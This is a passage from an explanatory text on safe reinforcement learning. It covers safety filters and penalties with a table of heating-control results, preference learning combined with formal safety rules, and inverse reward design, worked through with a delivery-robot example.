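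A filter guarantees only that the robot keeps its distance, so training still matters. Suppose a robot learns the direct route without a filter and its developer then adds one. The robot might walk four steps, find the way blocked by the person and stand there indefinitely. If it walked the four steps back and took the 12-step wide route, the trip would take 4 + 4 + 12 = 20 steps. A robot trained with the filter would have learned to take the wide route from the start.

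Chen and colleagues also trained policies for the heating and cooling systems, using a fixed penalty, a multiplier or a filter. The filter used a model of how airflow and heating change a room's temperature. Each cell in the table shows the total loss, then the part due to discomfort, both in thousandths per step. Lower numbers are better.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Filter |
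|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3, 21.9 | 93.2, 21.3 | 61.4, 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 49.9, 5.7 | 46.6, 2.2 | 43.7, 0.10 |
| 1,200,000 | 48.7, 10.1 | 37.8, 0.6 | 40.0, 0.12 |
| 3,000,000 | 47.1, 21.2 | 28.0, 1.6 | 57.2, 0.13 |

The filter kept rooms comfortable from the beginning, but late in training its policy started wasting energy. Chen and colleagues don't know why. The algorithm may have credited the policy's proposed action, although the building received the filter's replacement. With the fixed penalty, the policy never learned to keep rooms comfortable, even though the penalty was large enough in theory. The multiplier produced the lowest total loss, but discomfort was 1.6, about five times the 0.3 limit it was supposed to enforce. These figures average only two or three training runs in one simulator, so the ranking could easily change elsewhere.

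### Judgements for style, rules for safety

A developer can combine a filter with a reward learned from people. Ghoshana Bista's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proposes using human preferences for soft judgements and formal methods for hard safety requirements. This is an untested suggestion for research on communication networks and drones, but the division is sensible because people can judge style from short clips much better than they can judge crash rates.

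*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) develops a version of this idea in which the system learns preferences only among safe behaviours, even if people sometimes prefer unsafe ones. Raters who like fast deliveries could then influence how the robot takes the wide route but couldn't make it brush past someone.

The division is less clear when nobody can write the safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tries to learn the limits from preferences, in robot control, driving and language models. Such limits can have the same gaps and errors as a reward learned from people.

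### Treating the written reward as evidence

Limits and filters help with requirements that someone has identified. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, wanted a robot to be careful about requirements that its designer had forgotten. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and takes into account the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in that environment:

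P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

A higher β means that the robot trusts the designer more.

Suppose the delivery robot assigns a probability of 50% to each of two possible true rewards. One is −1 per step, and the other also subtracts 1.5 per close step. The designer could have written either, and wrote the first. If the training building was empty, both rewards would have led to the same trips, so the designer's choice is no evidence about whether close steps matter, and the probability that they do stays at 50%.

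If there was a person in the training building, leaving out the penalty is evidence that close steps don't matter to the designer. A designer who cared about close steps would have got a true return of −13 without the penalty and −12 with it, so with β = 1 they would leave it out 27% of the time. A designer who didn't care would have got −10 without it and −12 with it, and would leave it out 88% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that close steps matter falls from 50% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.88), or about 23%.

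The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. If the probability is 50%, the direct route has an expected return of (−10 − 13)/2 = −11.5. That is better than the wide route's −12, so a robot that maximises expected return will take the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead chose the plan with the best worst case over a sample of possible rewards. A robot that plans this way takes the wide route, even though nobody mentioned people, because that route's worst case is −12 and the direct route's is −13.

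The method was tested on grid maps with different kinds of terrain. The designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt to grass, and wrote a reward for a training map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. A robot that took the reward literally had no reason to avoid the lava, but the cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain.

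In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square, with no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava well when the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target. If the delivery robot's sensors classified a person as furniture, the robot would likewise have little evidence that it had met anything new.

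The main objection is that this kind of caution applies to good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. In a building with unfamiliar flooring on every route, the delivery robot might not move at all. How cautious it is depends partly on what it compares each plan with. If it compares every plan with staying where it is, great uncertainty will tend to keep it there. In the terrain tests, comparing plans with typical behaviour on the training map worked best, perhaps because the test maps were so similar.

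Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer about unfamiliar situations. Roy and colleagues cite two papers from 2018 that continued this work. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the robot chooses the questions whose answers would tell it most about the intended reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method infers a single reward that explains them all. With either method, a designer who had considered only empty buildings would get another chance to mention the person in the corridor.
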